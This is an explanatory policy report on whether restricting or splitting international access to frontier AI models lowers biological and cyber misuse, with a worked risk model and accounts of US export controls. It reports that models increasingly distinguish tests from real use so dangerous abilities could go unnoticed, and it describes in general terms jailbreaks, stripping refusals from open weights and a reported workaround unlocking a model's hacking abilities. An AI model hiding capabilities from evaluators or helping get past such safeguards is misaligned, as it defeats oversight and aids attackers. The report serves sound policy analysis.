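# How restricting or splitting international access to frontier AI affects biological and cyber misuse

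## What access to a frontier model means, and who restricts it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, and people in other countries usually reach them over the internet. Governments and the companies increasingly decide which countries get access, and one reason they give is misuse. A model that can explain laboratory work or find flaws in software can also help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network. Does keeping people in some countries from using the best models lead to fewer AI-assisted attacks worldwide, or more?

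Restricting access to a frontier model may keep a dangerous tool from an attacker. It may also push the attacker towards a model that nobody monitors, or keep the tool from people who would have used it to fix a flaw before it was exploited. Much depends on what "access" means, because the two main ways to give someone a model leave its developer with very different powers.

### Hosted access and open weights

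Training a model produces a large file of numbers called parameters or weights. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model.

Under hosted access, the provider keeps the model file and runs the model on computers it owns or rents. The user types a question into an app, or a program sends it through an API (application programming interface, a channel that lets one piece of software use another), and only the answer is sent back. The provider can therefore read the requests, link them to an account, refuse some of them, close the account, or switch the model off for everyone.

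The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file containing the model. Users download it, run it on their own machines and modify it as they like. The developer can't see what they do with it, and deleting the original file doesn't affect their copies.

Hosting a model gives its provider a chance to notice attackers and cut them off, but it does not keep them away. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, a policy analysis from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and internet agency, quotes a comment from OpenAI about state-linked groups that had used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 for cyber operations. OpenAI and Microsoft detected and disrupted them. OpenAI argued that with public weights, the same groups could have run the models on their own hardware without OpenAI noticing. NTIA also inferred from the case that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available.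 A later case cited in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, is consistent with this. Anthropic reported that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

### What counts as misuse

Biological misuse here means using a model to help obtain, make, modify or release a pathogen or toxin to cause harm. Cyber misuse means using one to help break into, steal from or disable computer systems, for example by finding an unknown flaw in a program and writing the code that exploits it. Attackers may be individuals, criminal groups or states, and a limit that stops one may not stop another. A lone attacker needs an account or a model to download, but a state can also set up front companies to get access, steal a model's weights or train its own model.

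Developers try to prevent misuse with safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, screen questions and answers with smaller models called classifiers, monitor accounts, and ban users. Only the trained refusals are built into an open-weight model, and a user who can modify the weights can train them away. A user of a hosted model has to get past the safeguards with a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting the model to answer what it would normally refuse.

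The harm that a model adds depends on its uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it, given everything else they can use, including textbooks, search engines and other models. A novice who cannot follow a laboratory protocol may gain a great deal from sustained help with troubleshooting, while an experienced virologist may gain very little. Uplift also shrinks if people can download a nearly equal model for free, so the same restriction can be useful one year and have almost no effect the next.

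### How restrictions differ

A state can impose limits on every company in its jurisdiction and penalize violations. A company's terms of service bind only its own customers, but the company can change them very quickly.

What is withheld matters at least as much. Limits on chips make it slower to build models and run them at scale, so they affect governments and large companies over years, and a person with a subscription never notices them. Limits on weights keep a finished model from being copied abroad. Only limits on hosted use take a working model away from an ordinary user.

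Restrictions also differ in whom they exclude, which can be users from rival countries, all foreigners, or everyone not on a vetted list. Whether a user counts as foreign or as belonging to a rival country can depend on their location, their citizenship, or where their employer's parent company is based. For example, a rule against Chinese users would exclude a Chinese engineer at a Canadian bank if it went by citizenship, but not if it went by the employer's parent company.

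Finally, a restriction is one-sided if only one bloc withholds its best models from outsiders, and two-sided if both do. Under a one-sided restriction, an excluded user can use the other bloc's models instead. The table sorts the main measures so far.

| Measure | Imposed by | What it withholds | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion rule, January 2025 | US government | Chips and closed weights | Companies, by location and headquarters |
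| Country and ownership limits | Developers | Hosted use | Users in unserved countries and companies owned from them |
| Trusted access programmes | Developers | The most capable or least restricted hosted models | Everyone whom the developer has not vetted |
| Directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | US government | Two models, including hosted use | All foreign nationals |
| Announcement No. 48, draft of October 2026 | Chinese government | Weights of frontier models | Recipients abroad |
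| Remote access rule, November 2026 | US government | Chips, including those in foreign data centres | Mainly companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries |

### The AI Diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the AI Diffusion rule in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency. The rule was the first US attempt to control the weights of advanced models worldwide, and its stated reasons included misuse by both state and non-state attackers. In the preamble, excerpted in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS cited intelligence assessments that advanced models could support powerful cyber attacks and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. It gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data, which could provide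 protocols and troubleshooting to people without the training to work them out.

The rule made closed weights a controlled export. A developer needed a licence to send them to any country if training had taken 10²⁶ or more operations (single steps of arithmetic), the threshold that JD Supra reports. BIS reasoned that an export to an ally also raised the risk of the technology reaching a country of concern, as Du (2025) explained in *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Caixin. Exceptions then softened the worldwide requirement according to country:

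- Companies in close allies such as Britain, Japan and Canada could receive chips and weights without an individual licence.
- China and other countries under a US arms embargo faced strict limits.
- Countries in between could import a capped amount of computing power from 2025 to 2027.

According to the rule's text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a subsidiary in an allied country did not qualify for the allied exception if its ultimate parent was based elsewhere. The rule also covered weights that a foreign developer had trained abroad on US-controlled chips.

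The framework left open two routes to models, public weights and API access. BIS did not control models whose weights were freely available to the public, as Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes. According to Du, officials thought the benefits of open models outweighed the threat. The conditions for approved foreign data centres expressly permitted API access to models, and would have forbidden it only if Washington had put the same restriction on computers inside the United States. This permission followed BIS's long-standing position that a foreigner who uses software on a US server, without downloading any of it, has not received an export. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position through BIS opinions going back to 2009.

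The rule was therefore a narrow barrier to misuse. It could have made obtaining a copy of a leading model and stripping out its safeguards harder for a state or a large company. A criminal or a lone attacker could still have used the hosted version, subject to whatever safeguards the provider ran, or downloaded the best open model.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 but was never tested in practice. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May, and on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said the rule would stifle innovation and downgrade dozens of countries to "second-tier status". A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), from the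 US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the rule was still legally in effect and that BIS had not taken the steps needed to rescind it.

On 19 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule deletes the control-list entry for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes, and returns to controlling chips. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, including China. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. BIS again cites weapons of mass destruction and cyber operations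 among its reasons, but the rule addresses these indirectly, by trying to stop Chinese companies from training and running advanced models on rented US chips. The rule is in force, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

### Companies' own limits

Developers restricted access to their models before any government asked them to. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared it with selected partners, so that people had time to study its effects. RUSI treats the tiered releases of 2026 as a continuation of that practice.

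Limits by country came with paid hosted services, which companies offer only in the places they list. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other places outside its list. This kind of block depends on where the user appears to be, so a Chinese group could still sign up through a subsidiary in, for example, Singapore. To prevent this, in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in a region it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. The rule resembles the headquarters test in the US chip rules, but a private firm applies it to its own customers.

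A company cannot limit access this way to a model whose weights it has published. When one developer limits access, excluded customers can still try another, unless the other developers set the same limit.

Some limits are formally company decisions but are made because the government asks for them. On 26 June 2026 a second US developer released its new models to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It did so at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and called the arrangement a short-term step. The request came two weeks after the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals.

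### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* concerns who sees a new model first, and it excludes no country. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), President Trump rejected a stronger version hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, and signed a scaled-back version on 2 June.

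The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The three agencies also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). They had until 1 August to design a framework for developers to engage with the government before release (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The review window is 30 days. On this description, the threshold depends only on cyber ability, so a model dangerous only in biology would not cross it.

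Participation is voluntary, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses that the order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or permit for developing or distributing a model. RUSI still sees the order as a precedent, because the US government gets its preview before any other partner or country, under criteria that are not public. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to general-purpose models, but its powers are set out in a published law. RUSI also questions how voluntary participation is, given that the directive to Anthropic came ten days after the order.

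The agencies finished the framework in August 2026, and the White House did not plan to publish it. According to a leak reported in Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the framework does not cover open-weight models. If that is right, the framework provides no federal review, even a voluntary one, before a US developer publishes a model's weights, which the developer can never take back.

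## How a change in access changes the risk: a worked model

People who disagree about restricting access to AI models mostly agree on how misuse leads to harm. Some think that keeping other countries away from the best models lowers misuse, some think that splitting access raises it, and others would grant access by individual user instead of by country. All three groups need to know who attempts an attack, which models they can reach, how often they succeed, how much damage a success does, and how much defenders prevent, but they estimate these differently. A short calculation shows which estimates decide the question, and why a ban can increase harm even when the model people switch to is much worse.

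### The parts of the risk

Analysts usually estimate a risk with few precedents by breaking it into parts that experts can judge separately. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies three parts: how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, how likely that sequence is to run to completion, and how much harm follows. For misuse, it splits the first part into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year, because AI may draw in new attackers as well as speed up existing ones.

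Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Because the four factors multiply, modest increases compound. If the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes, the success rate and the damage per successful attack all rose by 50%, total harm would be about five times as large. No single factor drove the increase in risk across the nine scenarios.

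These estimates assume that the attacker already has unrestricted use of a leading AI model. Murray and colleagues justify this by noting that determined attackers can currently jailbreak even frontier models, and they suggest that later versions of the estimates should be multiplied by the chance of obtaining such use. The estimates also leave out new defences that victims might adopt. A decision about access can change both that chance and those defences, so the calculation below includes them.

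Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a similar breakdown, analysing each threat by its source, the capability that enables it, and the environment in which people use the model.

### Who attempts harm

RAND, a US research organisation, sorts cyber attackers into five tiers of "operational capacity". Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, summarises them:

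- OC1: amateurs.
- OC2: professionals who take opportunities as they come, such as one skilled person with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment.
- OC3: crime syndicates and insiders.
- OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, which are mostly state agencies.
- OC5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions.

For biology, it is more natural to sort people by training. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the AI policy non-profit GovAI, Righetti (2025) counts about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 200 million others. Righetti roughly estimates that 20% of the first group, 1% of the second and 0.1% of the third could synthesise a virus in a laboratory without AI. AI help therefore has the most room to add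 capable people among the millions with some scientific training.

A ban affects these groups very differently. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Money and organisation help an attacker set up a front company in a permitted country. Infrastructure and technical skill help an attacker run a downloaded model and remove its refusals. An amateur with none of these may have no way around the ban.

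Developers rarely say which attackers they have in mind. Zhang surveyed the published safety policies of twelve frontier developers in April 2026 and found that many used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and that some described no attacker at all. Major developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely not published such descriptions. If one developer tests its safeguards against a lone student and another against a funded team, their results can't be used in the same calculation.

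### Marginal risk and substitution

Marginal risk is the harm that a model adds beyond what existing tools allow. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this idea to releases of open-weight models. It also applies to withholding a model, because a ban can prevent at most the harm that the model would add beyond what its users could do with the tools they can still access.

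The estimated effect of withholding a model can depend on the baseline. Murray and colleagues compare attackers who have AI with attackers who have practically none, which suits measuring what AI as a whole contributes. But someone who loses one AI model still has the others. Suppose that an attack succeeds 1% of the time without AI, 10% of the time with an open-weight model and 20% of the time with the withheld model. The withheld model raises the success rate by 19 percentage points compared with no AI, but by only 10 compared with the open-weight model. Zhang notes that analysts often struggle to agree on a baseline, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* finds that most evaluations still don't measure against one systematically.

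Substitution happens when a user who loses access to one model switches to another. An analysis that looks at one model at a time can easily miss it. Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, graded access on seven levels, from fully closed to fully open, and concluded with a working group of experts that the risk of malicious use rises with each increase in access. That is reasonable for a single model, but reducing access to one model may not reduce total misuse, because the people it turns away may switch to a more open one.

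### The condition

Take a group of would-be attackers who can use a protected hosted model today and will lose it under a ban. Five quantities describe what happens to their attempts:

- b is the share of attempts that the model's safeguards stop.
- p_F is the success rate of the attempts that get past the safeguards.
- e is the share of attackers who evade the ban and keep using the model.
- s is the share who move to another model.
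- p_O is the success rate with that other model, which is often an open-weight one with no working safeguards.

Before the ban, the expected number of successes per attempt is:

(1 − b) × p_F

After it, the evaders carry on as before and the movers succeed at the new rate:

e × (1 − b) × p_F + s × p_O

Taking one from the other shows that the ban lowers risk only if:

s × p_O < (1 − e) × (1 − b) × p_F

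The left side represents the successes that the ban creates by sending attackers to another model, and the right side represents those it prevents by taking the protected model away. An attacker who neither evades the ban nor moves drops out. One who carries on with a search engine and textbooks counts as a mover with a low p_O.

These numbers are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose the group makes 60 attempts. Safeguards stop 90% of them (b = 0.9), and a fifth of the remaining six succeed (p_F = 0.2), for an average of 1.2 successes. Now suppose a ban is imposed and nobody evades it (e = 0). If everyone moves to a model with a success rate of 0.1, half that of the withheld model, the average rises to 6 successes, five times as many, because nothing stops the other 54 attempts. If only two thirds move, and the model they find has a success rate of 0.02, the average falls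 to 0.8 and the ban has helped.

A ban helps most when the withheld model is powerful and poorly safeguarded. With b = 0.9 and everyone moving, the ban helps only if p_O is below 0.02, a tenth of p_F. With no safeguards, the group would have had 12 successes before the ban, and moving everyone to the model with a success rate of 0.1 would halve them.

Evasion changes the size of the effect but not its direction, as long as the evaders resemble the other attackers. If half of the 60 evade the ban and the other half move to the model with a success rate of 0.1, there are 3.6 successes, which is fewer than 6 but still three times the original number. In practice, more capable attackers will tend to be the ones who evade the ban, and their attempts succeed more often. A ban that can be evaded may therefore keep out amateurs but not the syndicates and states.

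### What refused attackers do next

The condition assumes that attackers give up when safeguards stop them, which makes open access look safer than it is. With or without a ban, anyone who is refused can try an open-weight model. If all 54 refused attempts in the example moved to the open-weight model, where the success rate is 0.1, they would add 5.4 successes. The total without a ban would then be 6.6, slightly worse than the 6 with a ban. The ban makes things worse only if more than one in nine of the refused attackers would have given up.

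*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that goes beyond refusals and bans by checking identities and reporting the worst cases to the police. An attacker who fears exposure may stop. By contrast, someone who loses access to a model because of their nationality has an ordinary reason to install an unmonitored one for everyday work, and then has it available if they later plan an attack. The size of these effects is unknown, and it can determine whether a change in access raises or lowers the risk.

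### Adding defence

A technically successful attempt can still fail if defenders have fixed the flaw, catch the intruder or contain the outbreak. If defenders lose access to the same model as attackers, they may stop fewer attempts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they stop half of the otherwise successful attempts before the ban and only a fifth afterwards.

| Invented case | Successes before defence | Share that defenders stop | Attacks that do harm |
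|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 1.2 | Half | 0.6 |
| Ban, and everyone moves to a model with p_O = 0.1 | 6 | A fifth | 4.8 |
| Ban, and two thirds move to a model with p_O = 0.02 | 0.8 | A fifth | 0.64 |

The ban that had cut successes by a third now results in slightly more harm than before. It would still have reduced harm if defenders had kept stopping more than a quarter of the attempts.

The table also leaves out some of the harm from weaker defence, because the same defenders face attackers who never used the withheld model. If they face ten other attacks a year and stop a fifth of them instead of half, eight get through instead of five. Those three extra harmful attacks outweigh any harm the ban could prevent in this example.

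Some defences don't depend on who can use which model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and the sequences they request, whatever software the customers used. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The 1.25% fell to 0.4% if frontier developers had to keep their weights closed and guard against jailbreaks, and DNA companies had to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures raise b, lower p_O and strengthen defence. A ban on foreign users of one hosted model does none of the three, so the forecast is poor evidence for such a ban.

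### How the answer changes with time

p_O rises as open-weight models improve. Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. In the favourable case above, 40 attackers moved to a model with a success rate of 0.02, which gave 0.8 successes. If that rate doubles every three months as better open models appear, the number of successes would rise to 1.6 after three months, 3.2 after six and 6.4 after nine. The ban would stop helping before the end of the second month, even without any loss of defence.

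Closed models improve too, and a government would probably extend the ban to each new one. If success rates with open and closed models both double every three months, the ratio between them stays constant and depends only on how far open models lag behind. Suppose everyone who loses access switches to an open model and nobody evades the ban. If the closed model's safeguards stop half of all attempts, the ban helps only when the lag is more than three months. If they stop 90%, the lag must be more than about ten months, and if they stop 99%, more than about twenty. The doubling time is invented, and success rates can't double forever, but in general, the better the safeguards on the withheld model, the longer the lag must be for a ban to help. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its November update, put the actual lag at less than a year and shrinking, though it compared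 general capabilities, not rates of successful attack.

An open model can also become more dangerous after its release. Besides training away its refusals, users can add harmful skills by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples). The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore warns that a comparison on release day doesn't show how much harm the model could cause later. A government that sets p_O once, from the model's launch scores, will probably set it too low.

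### Which terms are measured and which are guesses

The number of attempts and the damage per success appear on both sides of the condition, so they cancel if the ban doesn't change them. They then affect how much the risk changes, but not whether it rises or falls. The direction depends on the safeguards, the ratio of the two success rates, and the shares who evade and move.

A developer can measure b, within limits. Clymer and colleagues describe a method for a hypothetical developer. A "red team" of hired testers tries to get harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long each success takes. The developer then adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans and compares the total with the time novices would be willing to spend. Measured this way, b depends on the attacker's patience. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience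 and less than $30,000, and they count an attempt only if it takes more than two weeks of effort. A figure of 90% from an afternoon's testing would therefore be weak evidence about such attempts.

Researchers can partly measure success rates by running trials that compare people with and without a model on laboratory tasks, and by testing models directly on hacking tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) caution in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Estimating an actual attack's success rate from a test score also takes expert judgement. Murray and colleagues obtained estimates from nine human experts for only one of their nine cyber scenarios, and used a language model to simulate experts for the others. In the scenario that both groups judged, the humans predicted much larger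 increases in risk than the model did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

In biology, risk seems to rise by a smaller factor than skill. Righetti considers an AI system that enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise influenza and also helps plan an attack. The number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. Most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try than trained biologists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a similar pattern among forecasters, who associated a fivefold gain in laboratory performance with only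 a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

Estimates of how many people attempt an attack are close to guesses. For biology, Righetti cites a database with 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. Comparisons with past attacks suggest between 0.01 and 0.1 attempts a year per million people, while survey answers for science graduates ranged from below 0.01 to 100. Cyber attacks are better recorded, but Murray and colleagues point out that attackers publish little, victims often don't disclose attacks, and failed attempts rarely appear in the data. If the ban changes the number of attempts, that also affects whether the overall risk rises or falls. Righetti assumes, for example, that graduates would be twice as likely to try if they knew that AI had greatly improved their chances.

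The shares e and s are also guesses, and the estimate of s will be hard to improve. A provider can see that an account has become inactive but not whether its owner has switched to another model, so a ban can look more successful than it is. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the spread and use of open-weight models are difficult to track.

### Why averages mislead for rare catastrophes

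The condition treats all successes as equally damaging, which is tolerable for ordinary fraud but not for a pandemic. Suppose, with the invented rates from before, that 59 of the 60 attempts would each do one unit of damage if they succeeded, and the last would do 10,000. Without a ban, each has a 2% chance of success, which gives 1.2 expected successes and about 201 units of expected damage. If a ban makes the 59 minor attackers give up, but the most dangerous one moves to an open model and has a 3% chance of success, expected successes fall by more than 97%, to 0.03, while expected damage rises to 300 units.

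Real estimates depend just as heavily on the extreme cases. Righetti used records of natural epidemics to estimate how many people an engineered one might kill. Most of the averages lay between 1 and 4.5 million deaths. Excluding the small chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million people lowered them to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. In the scenario with AI help, Righetti's expected toll is 14,000 deaths a year, with a 90% range from about 1,200 to 305,000. That average combines about 99 years out of 100 with no such epidemic and one year in which at least 10,000 people would die. Murray and colleagues expect some cyber damage to follow a similar pattern, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount.

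Because epidemics are rare, a government that restricted access and then saw no epidemic for ten years would also have learned almost nothing about whether the restriction had worked. At a yearly risk of 0.15%, the chance of ten years without an epidemic is 98.5%. At 1.05%, seven times the risk, it is still 90%.

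## The case that restriction lowers misuse

Supporters of restriction argue that the best models give attackers help they can't get elsewhere, so keeping those models from some people prevents attacks or at least postpones them. US officials took this view when they cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models in June 2026. Some American writers compare dangerous AI abilities to nuclear and biological weapons and want governments to limit their spread. In China, some scholars want to stop developers from publishing the weights of models that could help people make weapons or find software flaws. These groups would restrict different things, but they rely on much the same argument:

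- The most capable models offer help that other models do not. Britain's AI Security Institute called the hacking ability of one Anthropic model a "step up" over other frontier models, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*.
- Some people and states will use that help to do harm. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that the spread of "capable AI hackers and virologists would lower barriers for rogue actors".
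- Restricting access takes the help away from them, or makes them wait for it.
- Waiting is worth something because defenders can use the time. In the words of Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, managing access "buys defenders a head start".

Supporters of restriction expect attackers' success rate with the model they switch to (p_O in the earlier calculation) to stay well below their success rate with the withheld model (p_F). They also expect defenders to stop a growing share of attacks while the restriction lasts.

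### Fewer hostile users

The main example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and judged too dangerous for general release. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. To use a vulnerability, attackers also need an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to break in, and writing one takes skilled people a lot of time. This is partly why, according to Just Security, attackers have historically exploited only 5–6% of known vulnerabilities. Mythos could write exploits on its own, potentially within minutes or hours of finding a flaw, which could put high-end hacking within reach of many more governments and criminal groups. Restricting access to it would therefore hinder a criminal group without exploit writers more than an intelligence agency that employs its own.

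The June dispute was about whether the public could already use these abilities. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to block its hacking skills. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies testing the model had found a workaround that unlocked its full cyber abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The White House had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings and considered them proof, according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). If the officials were right, a very powerful model was on sale with broken safeguards, and withholding a model helps most in that situation.

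Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes this. The company said that the demonstration it reviewed had identified only a few minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any workaround. On that account, attackers lost almost nothing when Fable went offline, because p_O was already about as high as p_F for these tasks.

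### Time to prepare

A restriction can also help even if it only delays attackers. The developer first gives the new model to people who maintain important software and few others. They use it to find flaws and write patches, and their customers install the patches. By the time attackers get a similar model, many of the flaws it would have found have been fixed.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing followed this plan, giving about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to Mythos along with $100 million in usage credits. The US executive order of 2 June rests on the same idea. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as a voluntary partnership in which the government, developers and infrastructure operators find and fix software flaws. The order also sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate scanning and patching (Jenner & Block, *New AI Executive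 Order*). During the June dispute, an official gave preparation as a reason for the ban itself, telling Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

One objection is that restriction takes a tool away from everyone, even though attackers will soon have an equally good one. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to the government that Chinese open-weight models were "only months behind the best American models".

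Supporters mostly accept that the delay is short. Just Security concedes that restricting release "only buys time". Ee and Kraprayoon compare it to the Covid-19 lockdowns, which cured no one but gave researchers and manufacturers time to develop and produce vaccines. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that defensive work should start at once because the window is narrow. Flaws patched during the restriction stay patched after it ends, so a few months of work can have lasting value.

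How much those months help depends on how fast people install patches. Suppose owners fix half the remaining vulnerable systems every month. After a three-month delay, 12.5% are still exposed. If fixing half takes a year, 84% are still exposed after the same delay. These figures are invented, but real systems differ about as much. A browser that updates itself is close to the fast case, while Hendrycks and colleagues point out that critical infrastructure can run unpatched software for years, sometimes because the operator can't interrupt the service. The head start therefore does least to protect the power grids and water systems whose failure would do the most damage.

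Defenders also need the model during the delay. Glasswing gave it to them, whereas the June directive led Anthropic to switch off both models for all its customers, including defenders. The preparation argument therefore supports Glasswing much more strongly than the directive. A drawback of Glasswing was that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Each new partner can fix more software, but access can also leak through it.

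In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the gap between the best models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During it, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences. Toner values this head start without believing in lasting restriction. The buffer exists because others need time to catch up with the frontier, whether or not a government bans anyone. A ban adds to it only if it slows the spread of dangerous abilities or keeps attackers off the frontier models in the meantime.

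*Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, applies the argument to biology and urges governments to prepare before a model with comparable biological abilities arrives. Preparation is harder in biology because a model that finds a software flaw can usually help fix it, but one that helps design a pathogen does not necessarily provide a vaccine. Making and distributing a vaccine also takes far longer than sending out a software update. An article in Just Security also argues that Glasswing suits cyber risks unusually well and that other dangers may need a different response.

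### Less opportunity to copy and probe

A developer can use another company's hosted model to improve its own through distillation, which means sending the hosted model many questions and training its own model on the answers. Restricting access leaves the developer with fewer accounts, so it collects fewer answers or has to pay intermediaries for them, and its model improves more slowly. If the developer would have published its model's weights, the restriction also delays when anyone can run a model with the copied abilities without safeguards. This delay keeps p_O low for longer, which could protect people even from attackers who never had an account with the restricted provider.

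It is uncertain how much restriction limits copying. Just Security expects that restricting Mythos would slow copying but not prevent it, and that exclusion would push Chinese companies to try harder. The evidence that copying worried the White House in June is weak. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relays a Semafor report, based on one unnamed source, that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

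Attackers can also use an account to search for jailbreaks, then sell or share the ones that work. Fewer hostile accounts mean fewer such attempts. But friendly testers also need access to search for jailbreaks, and some of them are foreign. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before release. A ban on all foreign nationals would have denied its staff access unless the Commerce Department had licensed them.

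### The power to withdraw a model

Even careful testing misses flaws, so supporters of restriction want someone to be able to withdraw a model after release. A provider that hosts its model can suspend it when someone reports a jailbreak, repair the safeguards and restore service. Officials told Politico that they had urged Anthropic in June to remove Fable voluntarily while it worked with them on the flaw, and that export controls were "a last resort". A person close to the company said that officials had made no such offer and had instead given it a 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat.

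David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, defended the controls. ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026) quotes him as hoping that Anthropic would fix the flaw, the government would lift the controls, and Fable would return to general release. He also asked how Anthropic could say a jailbreak was not serious if it let people operate "a cyber weapon".

On this account, the directive worked as a product recall. Export law gave the Commerce Department power over foreign users' access, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't tell foreign from American users at scale. But a recall doesn't need to mention nationality. *AI #179 Part 2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a more direct route proposed by two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require large providers to be able to shut down a model, or cut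 off customers, on request or in a crisis.

Withdrawing access to a model prevents only later use. An attacker who has already used the model to write an exploit keeps the exploit, and a rival who has collected its answers can still train on them. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can withdraw access to it.

### Dangerous abilities as a proliferation problem

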